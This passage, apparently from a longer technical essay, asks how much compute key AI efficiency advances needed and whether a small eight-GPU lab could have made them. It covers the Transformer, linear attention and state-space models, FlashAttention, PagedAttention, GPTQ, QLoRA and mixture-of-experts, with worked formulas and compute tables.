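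Outsiders soon repeated the main experiment on gaming GPUs. *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018) reports an English–German score of 26.37 for a Transformer with the base model's dimensions, trained on a single GTX 1080. *Neutron* (2019) describes a base model that was trained on two GTX 1080 Ti cards for 100,000 steps, the same number as the original, and scored higher. A university group could therefore have run the experiment in 2017, although these later researchers already knew which design and settings to use.

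### Components from other groups

Google's researchers took much of the rest of the Transformer from published work. They trained it with Adam, a method for adjusting parameters that Diederik Kingma of the University of Amsterdam and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto introduced in 2014. They split text with byte-pair encoding, from Edinburgh, and used layer normalisation, from Hinton's group in Toronto.

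He, Zhang and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, introduced residual connections in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. This let the team train image classifiers with up to 152 layers. Britz and colleagues later found that an eight-layer recurrent decoder for translation scored 1.42 without residual connections and 20.97 with the best version of them. The Transformer has a residual connection around every attention step and every small network.

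### What Google supplied besides eight GPUs

Google supplied an unusually large and experienced team. According to a footnote in the Transformer paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Shazeer proposed scaling by √dₖ and running attention calculations in parallel. Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", and Llion Jones tried others and wrote the first codebase. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, an intern from the University of Toronto, replaced that codebase with a faster one, Tensor2Tensor. *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation* (Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) has 13 authors, all from Google Brain or DeepMind.

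The first self-attention models only matched the best LSTM systems, and they pulled ahead after Shazeer joined and rewrote the code. Some of the progress also came from simplifying the model. At a 2024 NVIDIA event, Jones recalled that the team began removing parts to see how much worse the model would get, and "to our surprise it started getting better".

Nobody has published the number of training runs this took, but the base model was small. By the 6ND formula, training it 500 times would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% utilisation could now do in less than two days. The same runs would have taken 250 days on the team's machine, so in 2017 it helped a great deal to be at a company where researchers could run many variants at once.

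Google had also used far more compute for earlier translation experiments. Britz and colleagues, at Google Brain, used more than 250,000 GPU-hours on several hundred runs, the equivalent of running eight GPUs for three and a half years. The published Transformer experiments took about 3,300 GPU-hours. The earlier study ran on older, slower chips but still used more than twenty times as much compute.

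Most of Britz and colleagues' results concerned recurrent networks and were of little use for the Transformer, but one is directly relevant to its attention formula. They compared Bahdanau's scoring network, known as additive attention, with the less compute-intensive method of multiplying queries and keys without scaling.

| Entries per key | Additive attention (BLEU) | Unscaled multiplication (BLEU) |
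|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.23 | 22.03 |
| 256 | 22.33 | 22.33 |
| 512 | 22.47 | 21.78 |
| 1,024 | 22.10 | 18.22 |

With vectors of 256 entries, dot-product attention did as well as additive attention, and a researcher would naturally have chosen it because it needed less compute. At 1,024 entries it was almost four points worse. The models were still small at that vector size, so a modest sweep was enough to expose the problem. Vaswani and colleagues cite the study when they explain why they divide the dot products by √dₖ, a correction that adds almost no computation. Britz and colleagues had published their results three months before the Transformer paper, so an outside group could have used them too.

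Shazeer thought that the idea of attention-based networks was "in the air" at the time. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has perhaps a 2% chance of working. If we take this offhand figure literally, a lab would need to test about fifty ideas for each success. Fifty projects that each used the Transformer's published compute would total 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a week on eight H100s. Finding people to think of and program fifty good ideas would be much harder than finding that much compute.

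Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in the same interview that the company tests many ideas in small models and moves only the promising ones to larger experiments. Shazeer added that experiments at the largest scale don't get faster this way, since a lab can run only one at a time. A small lab could test ideas in small models but couldn't run the largest experiments.

The Transformer's importance also became clear in the last stage. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent, Aidan Gomez recalls that researchers knew larger networks tended to be better but had little idea how far to scale them. GPT-3's training used about 7,500 times as much compute as all the published Transformer experiments together. OpenAI paid for that run, so the company that showed how far the design could scale was not the one that invented it.

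### State-space models and linear attention

Gomez doubted that the Transformer was the best architecture, and thought that many others might perform as well if they made full use of the chips. But by then chip makers and programmers had optimised their products for Transformers. A new design might run 20% slower simply because nobody had written fast code for it, and on a large model that could cost a million dollars. He thought state-space models were the most promising alternative, if somebody built the software.

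A state-space model keeps a hidden state of fixed size, as an LSTM does, but updates it by a linear rule:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

Because the rule is linear, a computer can calculate the states for a whole text in parallel during training. When the model generates text, each new token takes the same amount of computation, however long the text is. Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré at Stanford made this practical in 2021 with S4, which uses a structured matrix A. S4 applies the same A and B to every token, so it can't keep an important word and ignore a trivial one. In 2023, Gu, by then at Carnegie Mellon, and Tri Dao of Princeton removed this limitation in Mamba by making the update depend on the current token. They also wrote a fast GPU program for it. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters and matched Transformers twice its size.

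Linear attention reaches a similar design from the other direction. Without the softmax, a model no longer has to keep every earlier key and value. It can add each pair to a single matrix S and multiply S by the query to get its output. As a text gets longer, however, more and more pairs share the same matrix and interfere with each other. DeltaNet, which Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA introduced in 2021, corrects the matrix instead of just adding to it:

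Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value that the matrix currently returns for the key kₜ, and vₜ is the value it should return. With βₜ = 1 and a key of length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. The original program had to process tokens in order, which made large models impractical. In 2024, Songlin Yang of MIT and colleagues found a way to process tokens in parallel. Later that year, Yang and two Nvidia researchers published Gated DeltaNet, which also multiplies the old matrix by a factor between 0 and 1 so the model can clear old information quickly.

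Companies then built much larger models on these designs. In September 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet and the rest use ordinary attention. A month later, Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters and the same three-to-one ratio of layers. Its version of Gated DeltaNet lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates. Alibaba kept Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5, whose first model, released in February 2026, has 397 billion parameters. Nvidia and IBM have combined a later version of Mamba with attention in their Nemotron and Granite models.

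The table applies the 6ND formula to the largest model in each research paper and to two of the production models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 18 days |
| DeltaNet (2024 version) | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
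| Kimi Linear | 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Qwen3-Next | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 years |

A small lab could train any of the three research models, though a proper comparison with other designs takes several runs of that size. Companies paid for the large-scale validation. Besides Alibaba and Moonshot, Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2024 to compare Mamba's successor with a Transformer. Each of these runs took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than thirty times as much as Mamba's largest run. The pure state-space model had trouble with tasks that required copying or looking up details from the text. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the Transformer on average, and most later production models are hybrids.

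MiniMax reached a different conclusion. Its M1 model of June 2025 had 456 billion parameters and used another form of linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but the company went back to ordinary attention throughout for its next model, M2. Its engineers explained that small hybrids had matched ordinary attention on the standard tests, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. M2 came out in October 2025, the same month as Kimi Linear, whose developers reported that their hybrid beat ordinary attention. The two companies used different forms of linear attention, different proportions of ordinary attention and different tests, so their results may differ because of details that small experiments don't reveal.

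## FlashAttention and other hardware-aware methods from university groups

MiniMax and Moonshot AI had to train large models to test linear attention, because it changes what a network computes. Hardware-aware methods instead keep the calculation the same, or nearly so, and rearrange it to suit the chip. University groups developed several of the most widely used ones on a single server. The best known is FlashAttention, which computes the Transformer's attention exactly but several times faster than earlier programs.

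### Why attention kept chips waiting

A GPU has a large, slow main memory and small, fast memories next to its processors. Nvidia's A100, the chip used in the original FlashAttention experiments, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory and reads it at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processors has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory. Together these memories hold only about 20 megabytes but supply data at roughly 19 terabytes per second.

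The A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 400 in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number from main memory. Multiplying large matrices still keeps the chip busy, but the softmax needs only a few operations per number, so the chip spends most of that step waiting for data.

A standard attention program first multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the n × n table of scores to main memory. It then reads the scores back, turns them into weights and writes the weights. Finally, it reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each table in GPT-2 has about a million entries, 16 times as many as the queries, keys or values. A table of this size moves between the chip and main memory four times.

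Many researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) points out that many of these approximations reduced arithmetic without saving time, because their inventors had ignored the time it takes to move data.

### How FlashAttention avoids the big table

Four of the five FlashAttention authors worked at Stanford and the fifth, Atri Rudra, at the University at Buffalo. Their program splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in on-chip memory, a technique called tiling. It loads a block of keys and values, computes their scores for a block of queries, and uses the scores immediately before discarding them, so the full table of scores never goes to main memory.

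The softmax makes this difficult, because it divides each weight by a sum over the whole row, and the program sees only one block at a time. The solution is to keep running totals and correct them as new blocks arrive. For one query and block j, with scores s and values v, the program calculates

mⱼ = the largest score in the block

ℓⱼ = the sum of e^(s − mⱼ)

aⱼ = the sum of e^(s − mⱼ) × v

Subtracting the largest score stops the exponentials from becoming too big for the chip's number format. But each block has its own largest score, so the program has to rescale the totals before it can add them:

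m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) ℓ₂

a = e^(m₁ − m) a₁ + e^(m₂ − m) a₂

After the last block, the output is a / ℓ. (The first version of FlashAttention divided after every block, which gives the same result with slightly more work.)

In the previous section's example, "bank" had scores of 1 for "arrived", 0 for "the" and 3 for "river". Suppose these three words' values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 40, and that the first block holds "arrived" and "the" and the second holds "river". The largest score is 1 in the first block and 3 overall, so the program multiplies the first block's totals by e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

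| | Block 1 | Block 1 after rescaling | Block 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.368 | 0.185 | 1 | 1.185 |
| a | 10 + 20e⁻¹ = 17.36 | 2.35 | 40 | 42.35 |

The output is 42.35 / 1.185 ≈ 35.7. Averaging the three values with the ordinary softmax weights from that example also gives 35.7. The program merges any further blocks into the totals in the same way.

The backward pass of training uses the attention weights again, so standard programs store the whole table of them. FlashAttention stores only the output and the running totals, and recomputes the weights block by block. Dao and colleagues measured one forward and backward pass of attention on an A100, with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium and 64 texts of 1,024 tokens.

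| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, relative to standard | 1 | 1.13 |
| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than the standard attention program but runs almost six times as fast. The standard program moves 40.3 gigabytes of data, which takes at least 27 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, or nearly two thirds of its running time.

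For a long text of n tokens, standard attention needs on the order of n² accesses to main memory, and FlashAttention needs on the order of n²d²/M, where d is the number of entries in a key and M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory. With d = 64 and M around 50,000, d²/M is about 0.08. Memory accesses still grow with the square of the text's length in both methods. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

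### Minutes of testing and weeks of training

FlashAttention gives the same output as standard attention, apart from rounding, so nobody needs to train a model to check that it works. A programmer can run both on random numbers on one GPU and compare their outputs and speeds.

The Stanford group trained models on a server with eight A100s to show how much time the method saves compared with two widely used programs.

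| Program | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 21.0 days |
| Nvidia's Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 11.5 days |
| FlashAttention | 2.7 days | 6.9 days |

The finished models predicted unseen text equally well. The group also trained BERT-large to a target accuracy in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 minutes for the Nvidia program that held the speed record.

The two FlashAttention runs in the table took 9.6 days in total. Eight A100s at 30% utilisation would do roughly 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time, which is Barnett's estimate, so the estimate seems to leave out the four runs with the older programs. Those runs trained the same models, so all six would come to about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a week on eight H100s. The six runs would have taken eight weeks on the A100 server if done one after another, with more than half of that time spent on the Hugging Face runs.

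The group did need training runs to show that models improve when they can read longer texts. Training GPT-2 small with four times the usual text length took 3.6 days, still less than Megatron-LM took with the usual length. The longer texts lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to 17.5. A model trained with FlashAttention was also the first Transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test of whether a line connects two points in an image. It read each image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and was right 61.4% of the time.

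### Earlier work at Nvidia and Google

Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein of Nvidia had already published a version of the running softmax in 2018. At Google, Rabe and Staats applied the same idea to attention in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021), five months before FlashAttention appeared. They measured their method's speed and memory use on a single TPUv3, one of Google's AI chips. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the method cut the extra memory from 1 gigabyte to 17 megabytes. Barnett estimates that their experiments used 1.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the eight-H100 server could do in about ten minutes.

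Their program saved memory but not time. At 16,384 tokens it was 13% slower than standard attention, and 35% slower with the backward pass. Rabe and Staats later suggested that they saw no speedup partly because the TPU's memory is already fast enough to keep up with its arithmetic. The Stanford group worked on Nvidia chips, where memory was slower relative to arithmetic. Starting from attention code that Nvidia had published, they wrote the whole calculation as one kernel, a single GPU program, so that intermediate results didn't have to go back to the GPU's main memory.

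Google and Nvidia therefore had most of what FlashAttention required, and far more compute than Stanford. They still needed to recognize that reducing memory traffic could make attention faster, and to write the difficult low-level code to do it.

### New versions for new chips

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divided the work better among the A100's processors and roughly doubled the speed. Dao, the only author, was moving from Stanford to Princeton. Two of the main ideas, swapping the order of the loops over blocks and splitting long texts among processors, came from an implementation by Philippe Tillet of OpenAI. Later versions had more authors, many of them at companies.

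| Version | Date | Authors' affiliations | Chip | Best 16-bit speed, as a share of the chip's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2022 | Stanford, Buffalo | A100 | about 40% |
| 2 | July 2023 | Princeton, Stanford | A100 | 73% |
| 3 | July 2024 | Colfax Research, Meta, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Princeton, Together AI | H100 | 75% |
| 4 | March 2026 | Princeton, Meta, Colfax Research, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Together AI | B200 | 71% |

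FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's maximum speed, because it didn't use the chip's new features. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) explain in *FlashAttention-3* that the bottleneck had also shifted towards the softmax's exponentials. An H100 does 989 trillion matrix operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. The softmax needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations when keys have 128 entries, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix multiplications. In version 3, two groups of threads take turns, one computing exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. This raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s in one test, and other changes brought the best result to 740. The later conference version reports 840.

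Nvidia's B200 doubled the speed of matrix multiplication again but computes exponentials no faster per processor. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates some exponentials with polynomials on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, and skips the rescaling step when it isn't necessary. It reaches 1,613 TFLOP/s and was up to 1.3 times faster than Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, until Nvidia adopted many of its techniques. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) have since beaten it by 7.3% on average in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. All three work at companies, two at Meta and one at Colfax Research.

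### How much the later versions owed to companies

FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 don't seem to have required early access to chips. The H100 had been shipping for well over a year when FlashAttention-3 appeared, as had the B200 when FlashAttention-4 did. The benchmarks for both ran on single GPUs.

Expert help from Nvidia seems to have mattered more. Shah and colleagues thank its engineers for explaining how to program the H100 and for the idea behind one of the 8-bit techniques. They also adapted the alternating schedule from Nvidia's open-source CUTLASS library. Nvidia's *Next Generation of FlashAttention* describes version 3 as a collaboration. Zadouri and colleagues mention "constant discussions" with three Nvidia teams. Meta, Together AI and Princeton provided compute for versions 3 and 4, and xAI also provided compute for version 4.

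Dao had also joined Together AI, a cloud company, in 2023. The company's post on Dao's *FlashAttention-2* includes praise from Vijay Thakkar, an Nvidia engineer who co-authored the next two versions.

University groups might have developed FlashAttention-3 without the company co-authors, though perhaps more slowly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ThunderKittens, a programming toolkit from Stanford, had already sped up attention on the H100. FlashAttention-3 also relies on warp specialisation, in which some of a chip's threads fetch data while others calculate. Barnett traces this technique to a 2014 academic paper that used hardware capable of only 4.5 TFLOP/s.

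Researchers have to redo some of this work for each new generation of chips. *FlashAttention-3* doesn't run on the B200, and the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention-3's 8-bit speedups aren't available on the A100 or older chips. A group that never gets a new chip can't tune a program for it, but doesn't need to, because it won't run anything on that chip.

### Methods for running and adapting finished models

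University groups also developed influential methods for running trained models, such as PagedAttention, though Barnett's catalogue doesn't cover them. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For Meta's OPT model with 13 billion parameters, this takes about 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens. Earlier serving programs reserved a continuous block of memory for the longest possible answer, and only 20 to 38% of it held actual tokens.

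In 2023, Woosuk Kwon of Berkeley and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, developed PagedAttention, which adapts the way operating systems manage memory. It divides the memory into blocks for 16 tokens each, assigns blocks only as the text grows and tracks their locations in a table. Looking up the blocks makes the attention step 20 to 26% slower, but the server can handle many more users at once. The group's serving program, vLLM, produced two to four times as much text as the best earlier systems without making users wait longer. They tested it on one to eight A100s and trained no models.

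In 2022, Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, with colleagues at ETH Zurich, published GPTQ, which shrinks a trained model by storing each parameter in 3 or 4 bits instead of 16. Simple rounding makes the model too inaccurate at that precision. For each layer with parameters W and typical inputs X, GPTQ looks for low-precision parameters Ŵ that keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. It rounds the parameters one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error.

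One A100 took about four hours to compress OPT-175B, Meta's version of GPT-3. Even at the chip's maximum speed, that is less than 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 8.34 to 8.37, while simple rounding raised it to 10.54. At 3 bits, the model fit on one A100 instead of five and generated text about three times faster. Because compression changes the model's output, the researchers had to test large models, but testing took far less compute than training, for which Meta had used 992 A100s. Open-source developers later built llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers.

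QLoRA uses similar compression to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Ordinary fine-tuning of Meta's largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, needs more than 780 gigabytes. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington compressed the parameters to 4 bits each and fine-tuned the model on one 48-gigabyte GPU. They used LoRA, a method from Microsoft that freezes the original parameters and trains only small added matrices. The group fine-tuned more than 1,000 models to check that the compression did not harm performance.

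Their best model took 24 hours to fine-tune and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 questions. GPT-4 graded the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on harder tasks. Most of the model's ability came from LLaMA, which Meta had trained on 2,048 A100s.

Triton is a programming language for GPU kernels that Tillet began developing as a doctoral student at Harvard. Programmers describe operations on whole blocks of numbers, and the compiler divides the work among threads and manages on-chip memory. In 2019, Tillet and two colleagues tested it on a GTX 1070, a gaming card, where it multiplied matrices about as fast as Nvidia's library. Tillet then joined OpenAI, which released a new version in 2021. Stashuk and colleagues wrote their faster attention kernel in an extension of Triton.

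### Savings in time, memory and FLOP

None of these methods reduces the FLOP needed to pre-train a model to a given quality, so their compute-equivalent gain is about 1.

| Method | Training FLOP | Main saving |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Slightly more | Training time and memory |
| PagedAttention | No change | Number of GPUs needed to serve users |
| GPTQ | No change | Memory and time when generating text |
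| QLoRA | No change in pre-training | Memory when fine-tuning |
| Triton | No change | Programmers' time |

FlashAttention would therefore let a lab do more training under a hardware cap but not under a FLOP cap. The size of the gain depends on text length. When Dao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on eight A100s, FlashAttention-2 raised the speed per chip from 142 to 196 TFLOP/s with texts of 2,048 tokens (a factor of 1.4) and from 72 to 220 TFLOP/s with texts of 8,192 tokens (a factor of 3.1). Ring Attention, which Barnett's catalogue lists as context parallelism, spreads the same block-by-block calculation across many chips.

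GPTQ and QLoRA help a small lab only if it can get a large model that somebody else has trained. PagedAttention makes any model cheaper to serve. It can also speed up research in which models generate large amounts of text, such as reinforcement learning.

### Kernels written by AI

Writing fast kernels takes rare expertise, but it suits AI agents because a computer can check a kernel's output and measure its speed. *AutoKernel* (March 2026) still describes FlashAttention and similar libraries as the ceiling its agent works toward. *AVO* (2026), which applies an agent-driven search to attention, notes that improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep hardware knowledge and much repetitive debugging.

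Agents have since done well on less optimized kernels. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports kernels for the B200 that ran 1.12 to 29.68 times faster than those in FlashInfer, an open-source library. Where the speedup was nearly thirtyfold, the FlashInfer kernel was probably poorly suited to the task. Humans also supplied reference material and helped interpret the measurements, and agents working entirely alone produced slower kernels.

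A month later, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) obtained large speedups over standard PyTorch code on the B200 without anyone writing or tuning a kernel by hand. People still designed the workflow, which made the agents prove each kernel correct before trying to speed it up.

*D2K-Bench* (2026) measures how much expert advice still helps models write GPU kernels. Five models each wrote kernels for 26 tasks on B200s. An expert's description of a good design raised the share of correct results from 93.1% to 98.5%. It also raised the average speed score from 1.46 to 1.95, even though the models failed to carry out parts of the designs. Current models can usually write working kernels on their own, but human ideas still help make them faster.

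*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), which adapts FlashAttention-4 to 4-bit numbers, has a single author, who used AI tools to help write the code, run the experiments and analyse the data. Such tools could make small groups less dependent on Nvidia's engineers, but AI agents need compute of their own. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* used about 1.9 billion tokens. If the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, processing every token once would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly two thirds of Barnett's estimate for the original FlashAttention experiments. The true figure could be much lower, because agents reread the same text many times and servers can store the results instead of recomputing them.

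## Mixture-of-experts and parallel training, developed on many chips

FlashAttention and similar methods use a chip more efficiently without changing the model. Two other families of methods, mixture-of-experts and parallel training, were developed on clusters, usually by groups with far more than eight GPUs. Mixture-of-experts gives a model many more parameters without more arithmetic per token, and parallel training divides one model among many chips. A small lab could have done most of the important mixture-of-experts experiments, but not most of the parallel training ones.

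### How a router chooses experts

After attention, an ordinary Transformer layer passes every token through the same small feed-forward network. These networks hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's numbers x by a learned matrix W to get one score per expert, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. The layer's output is

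y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), with g(x) = softmax(top k entries of Wx)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2. The first two experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the chip never computes the other two.

For example, suppose a model has 1 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 16 experts with 1 billion parameters each, counting all layers. If the router picks two experts per token, each token uses only 3 billion of the model's 17 billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, training takes 18 billion FLOP per token, compared with 102 billion for an ordinary "dense" model with 17 billion parameters. Memory use still depends on the total number of parameters. Ordinary training keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, so this model needs about 272 gigabytes, while a dense model with 3 billion parameters needs about 48.

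Routers tend to settle on a few favourite experts. These get more training, improve faster and so attract still more tokens, while the rest learn almost nothing. The usual remedy is a penalty for imbalance. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, add this term to the prediction error:

αN Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant (0.01). With four experts in perfect balance, every f and P is ¼ and NΣfᵢPᵢ is 1. If the router sends all tokens to one expert with near certainty, NΣfᵢPᵢ rises to about 4. Engineers also limit how many tokens an expert may process at once. Tokens over the limit skip the experts, and the residual connection carries them to the next layer.

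### What was missing between 1991 and 2017

Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan of MIT, with Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. They tested the idea by training a system to tell vowels apart. All the experts ran on every training example, so the method divided up the task but saved no computation. In 2013, David Eigen and two colleagues used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network and suggested that skipping most of the experts could save computation.

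Hinton was also among the researchers who made mixtures of experts practical 26 years after the original paper. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), all but one of them at Google Brain, placed up to 131,072 experts between two LSTM layers. Earlier attempts had failed, they wrote, partly because GPUs are good at large blocks of arithmetic but bad at branching, networks between chips are slow, and routers need extra loss terms to stay balanced. They also wrote that earlier datasets, with at most 600,000 images, were too small to train billions of parameters.

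Another obstacle was that each expert received too few tokens at a time. If a chip processes b tokens and the router picks k of n experts for each token, each expert gets about kb/n tokens. With 1,000 tokens and 4 of 256 experts, each expert gets about 16, and the chip spends most of its time fetching the experts' parameters. Shazeer and colleagues kept one shared copy of each expert and sent it tokens from every chip, so with 16 chips each expert gets 250 tokens.

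Balancing the load across experts was also important. Adding two balancing terms to the loss reduced the busiest expert's load from 17.8 to 1.14 times the average and lowered the model's perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6.

On a public benchmark of about 829 million words, a mixture-of-experts model with 4.3 billion parameters outside its input and output layers slightly beat the best published LSTM after the same number of passes through the data, with 6% as much arithmetic per word. It trained in 15 hours on 16 K40 GPUs, while the LSTM took 59 hours on 32, so it used 13% as much GPU time. Adding experts helped less and less on this dataset once they held more than about a billion parameters in total, but on 100 billion words from Google's internal news collection, it kept helping noticeably up to 68 billion parameters.

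The two largest models ran on 64 and 128 GPUs, because the parameters didn't fit on fewer. The 128 K40s together could do about 550 TFLOP/s, little more than half the speed of one H100, but they had more than twice the memory of eight H100s.

Researchers in 1991 lacked the compute for this experiment. The largest model on the public benchmark used about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 1991 about 20 years. By the mid-2010s, a well-equipped university group could have run the same experiment on 32 GPUs, but it still lacked a solution to the balancing and batching problems, and text on the scale of Google's.

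### From GShard to OLMoE

*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) put experts into every other layer of a Transformer that translated 100 languages into English. The researchers, all at Google, trained a model with 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 TPU v3 cores, the equivalent of about 127 H100s. Their best dense model had only 2.3 billion parameters, needed six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well. The routing was a variant of the 2017 method. The main novelty was a compiler that automatically divides a program among thousands of chips, and developing it did require a large cluster.

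Fedus and colleagues, also at Google, simplified the router so that it picks a single expert per token. Shazeer had earlier assumed that a router needed to compare at least two experts to learn. Training in a 16-bit format tended to fail, which the team fixed by computing only the router in 32 bits. They also made training more stable by starting from smaller random parameters.

Their model with 64 experts matched Google's dense T5-Base in a seventh of the training time. The comparison showed that the method worked, and a small lab could have run it, since it used 32 TPU v3 cores, which together have about the capacity of two H100s. Even two experts gave some benefit. The team then trained models with up to a trillion parameters, which reached the quality of the largest T5 four times faster, and the trillion-parameter models made the paper famous.

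In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) split each expert into four smaller ones and picked four times as many. This keeps the computation the same but increases the number of possible combinations, for example from 120 when choosing 2 of 16 experts to about 4.4 billion when choosing 8 of 64. They also made one expert process every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge.

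DeepSeek first compared designs with 2 billion total and 0.3 billion active parameters, small enough for each GPU to hold a whole model. Its own design matched a GShard-style model that had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. DeepSeek then trained a 16-billion-parameter version, which used 40% of the computation of the company's dense 7-billion-parameter model and performed about as well. It was better at recalling facts (64.8% against 59.7% on the TriviaQA test) and worse at multiple-choice exams (45.0% against 48.2% on MMLU).

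Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the paper's figures, each 2-billion-parameter run took only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the larger models must account for nearly all of the total.

The balancing penalty can push the router away from the best expert for a token, so later in 2024 DeepSeek researchers replaced most of it with a small bias added to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, they raised the bias for experts that had received too few tokens and lowered it for those that had received too many. Barnett estimates that this work used 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or ten days on eight H100s.

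In September 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released OLMoE with its data, code and training logs. The model has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active, and the institute trained it on about 5 trillion tokens. In the team's experiments, an expert shared by all tokens made results slightly worse, contrary to DeepSeek's finding. A mixture-of-experts model matched a dense one using about a third of the FLOP, but it took about half the training time because the mixture-of-experts model was larger and ran more slowly on the same chips.

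The table estimates what some of these runs would require on eight H100s at 40% utilisation. The two TPU figures are upper limits, calculated as if the original chips ran at full speed.

| Training run | Year | FLOP | Time on eight H100s | Memory at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM with experts on the public benchmark | 2017 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 44 minutes | 96 GB |
| GShard, 600 billion parameters | 2020 | Up to 4.4 × 10²² | Up to 160 days | 9,600 GB |
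| Switch Transformer, 128 experts | 2021 | Up to 4.4 × 10²⁰ | Up to 39 hours | 118 GB |
| DeepSeekMoE, 2 billion parameters | 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 18 hours | 32 GB |
| DeepSeekMoE, 16 billion parameters | 2024 | 3.6 × 10²² | 133 days | 262 GB |
| OLMoE | 2024 | 4 × 10²² | 146 days | 110 GB |

Only the GShard model would exceed the server's 640 gigabytes. A small lab could therefore have compared one expert with two, or large experts with small ones, in a few days per run. It would have more trouble making full use of the results, because a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, would need the memory of about 134 H100s for ordinary training. Under a hardware cap, memory would limit the number of experts long before adding more stopped helping.

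### How much computation the experts save

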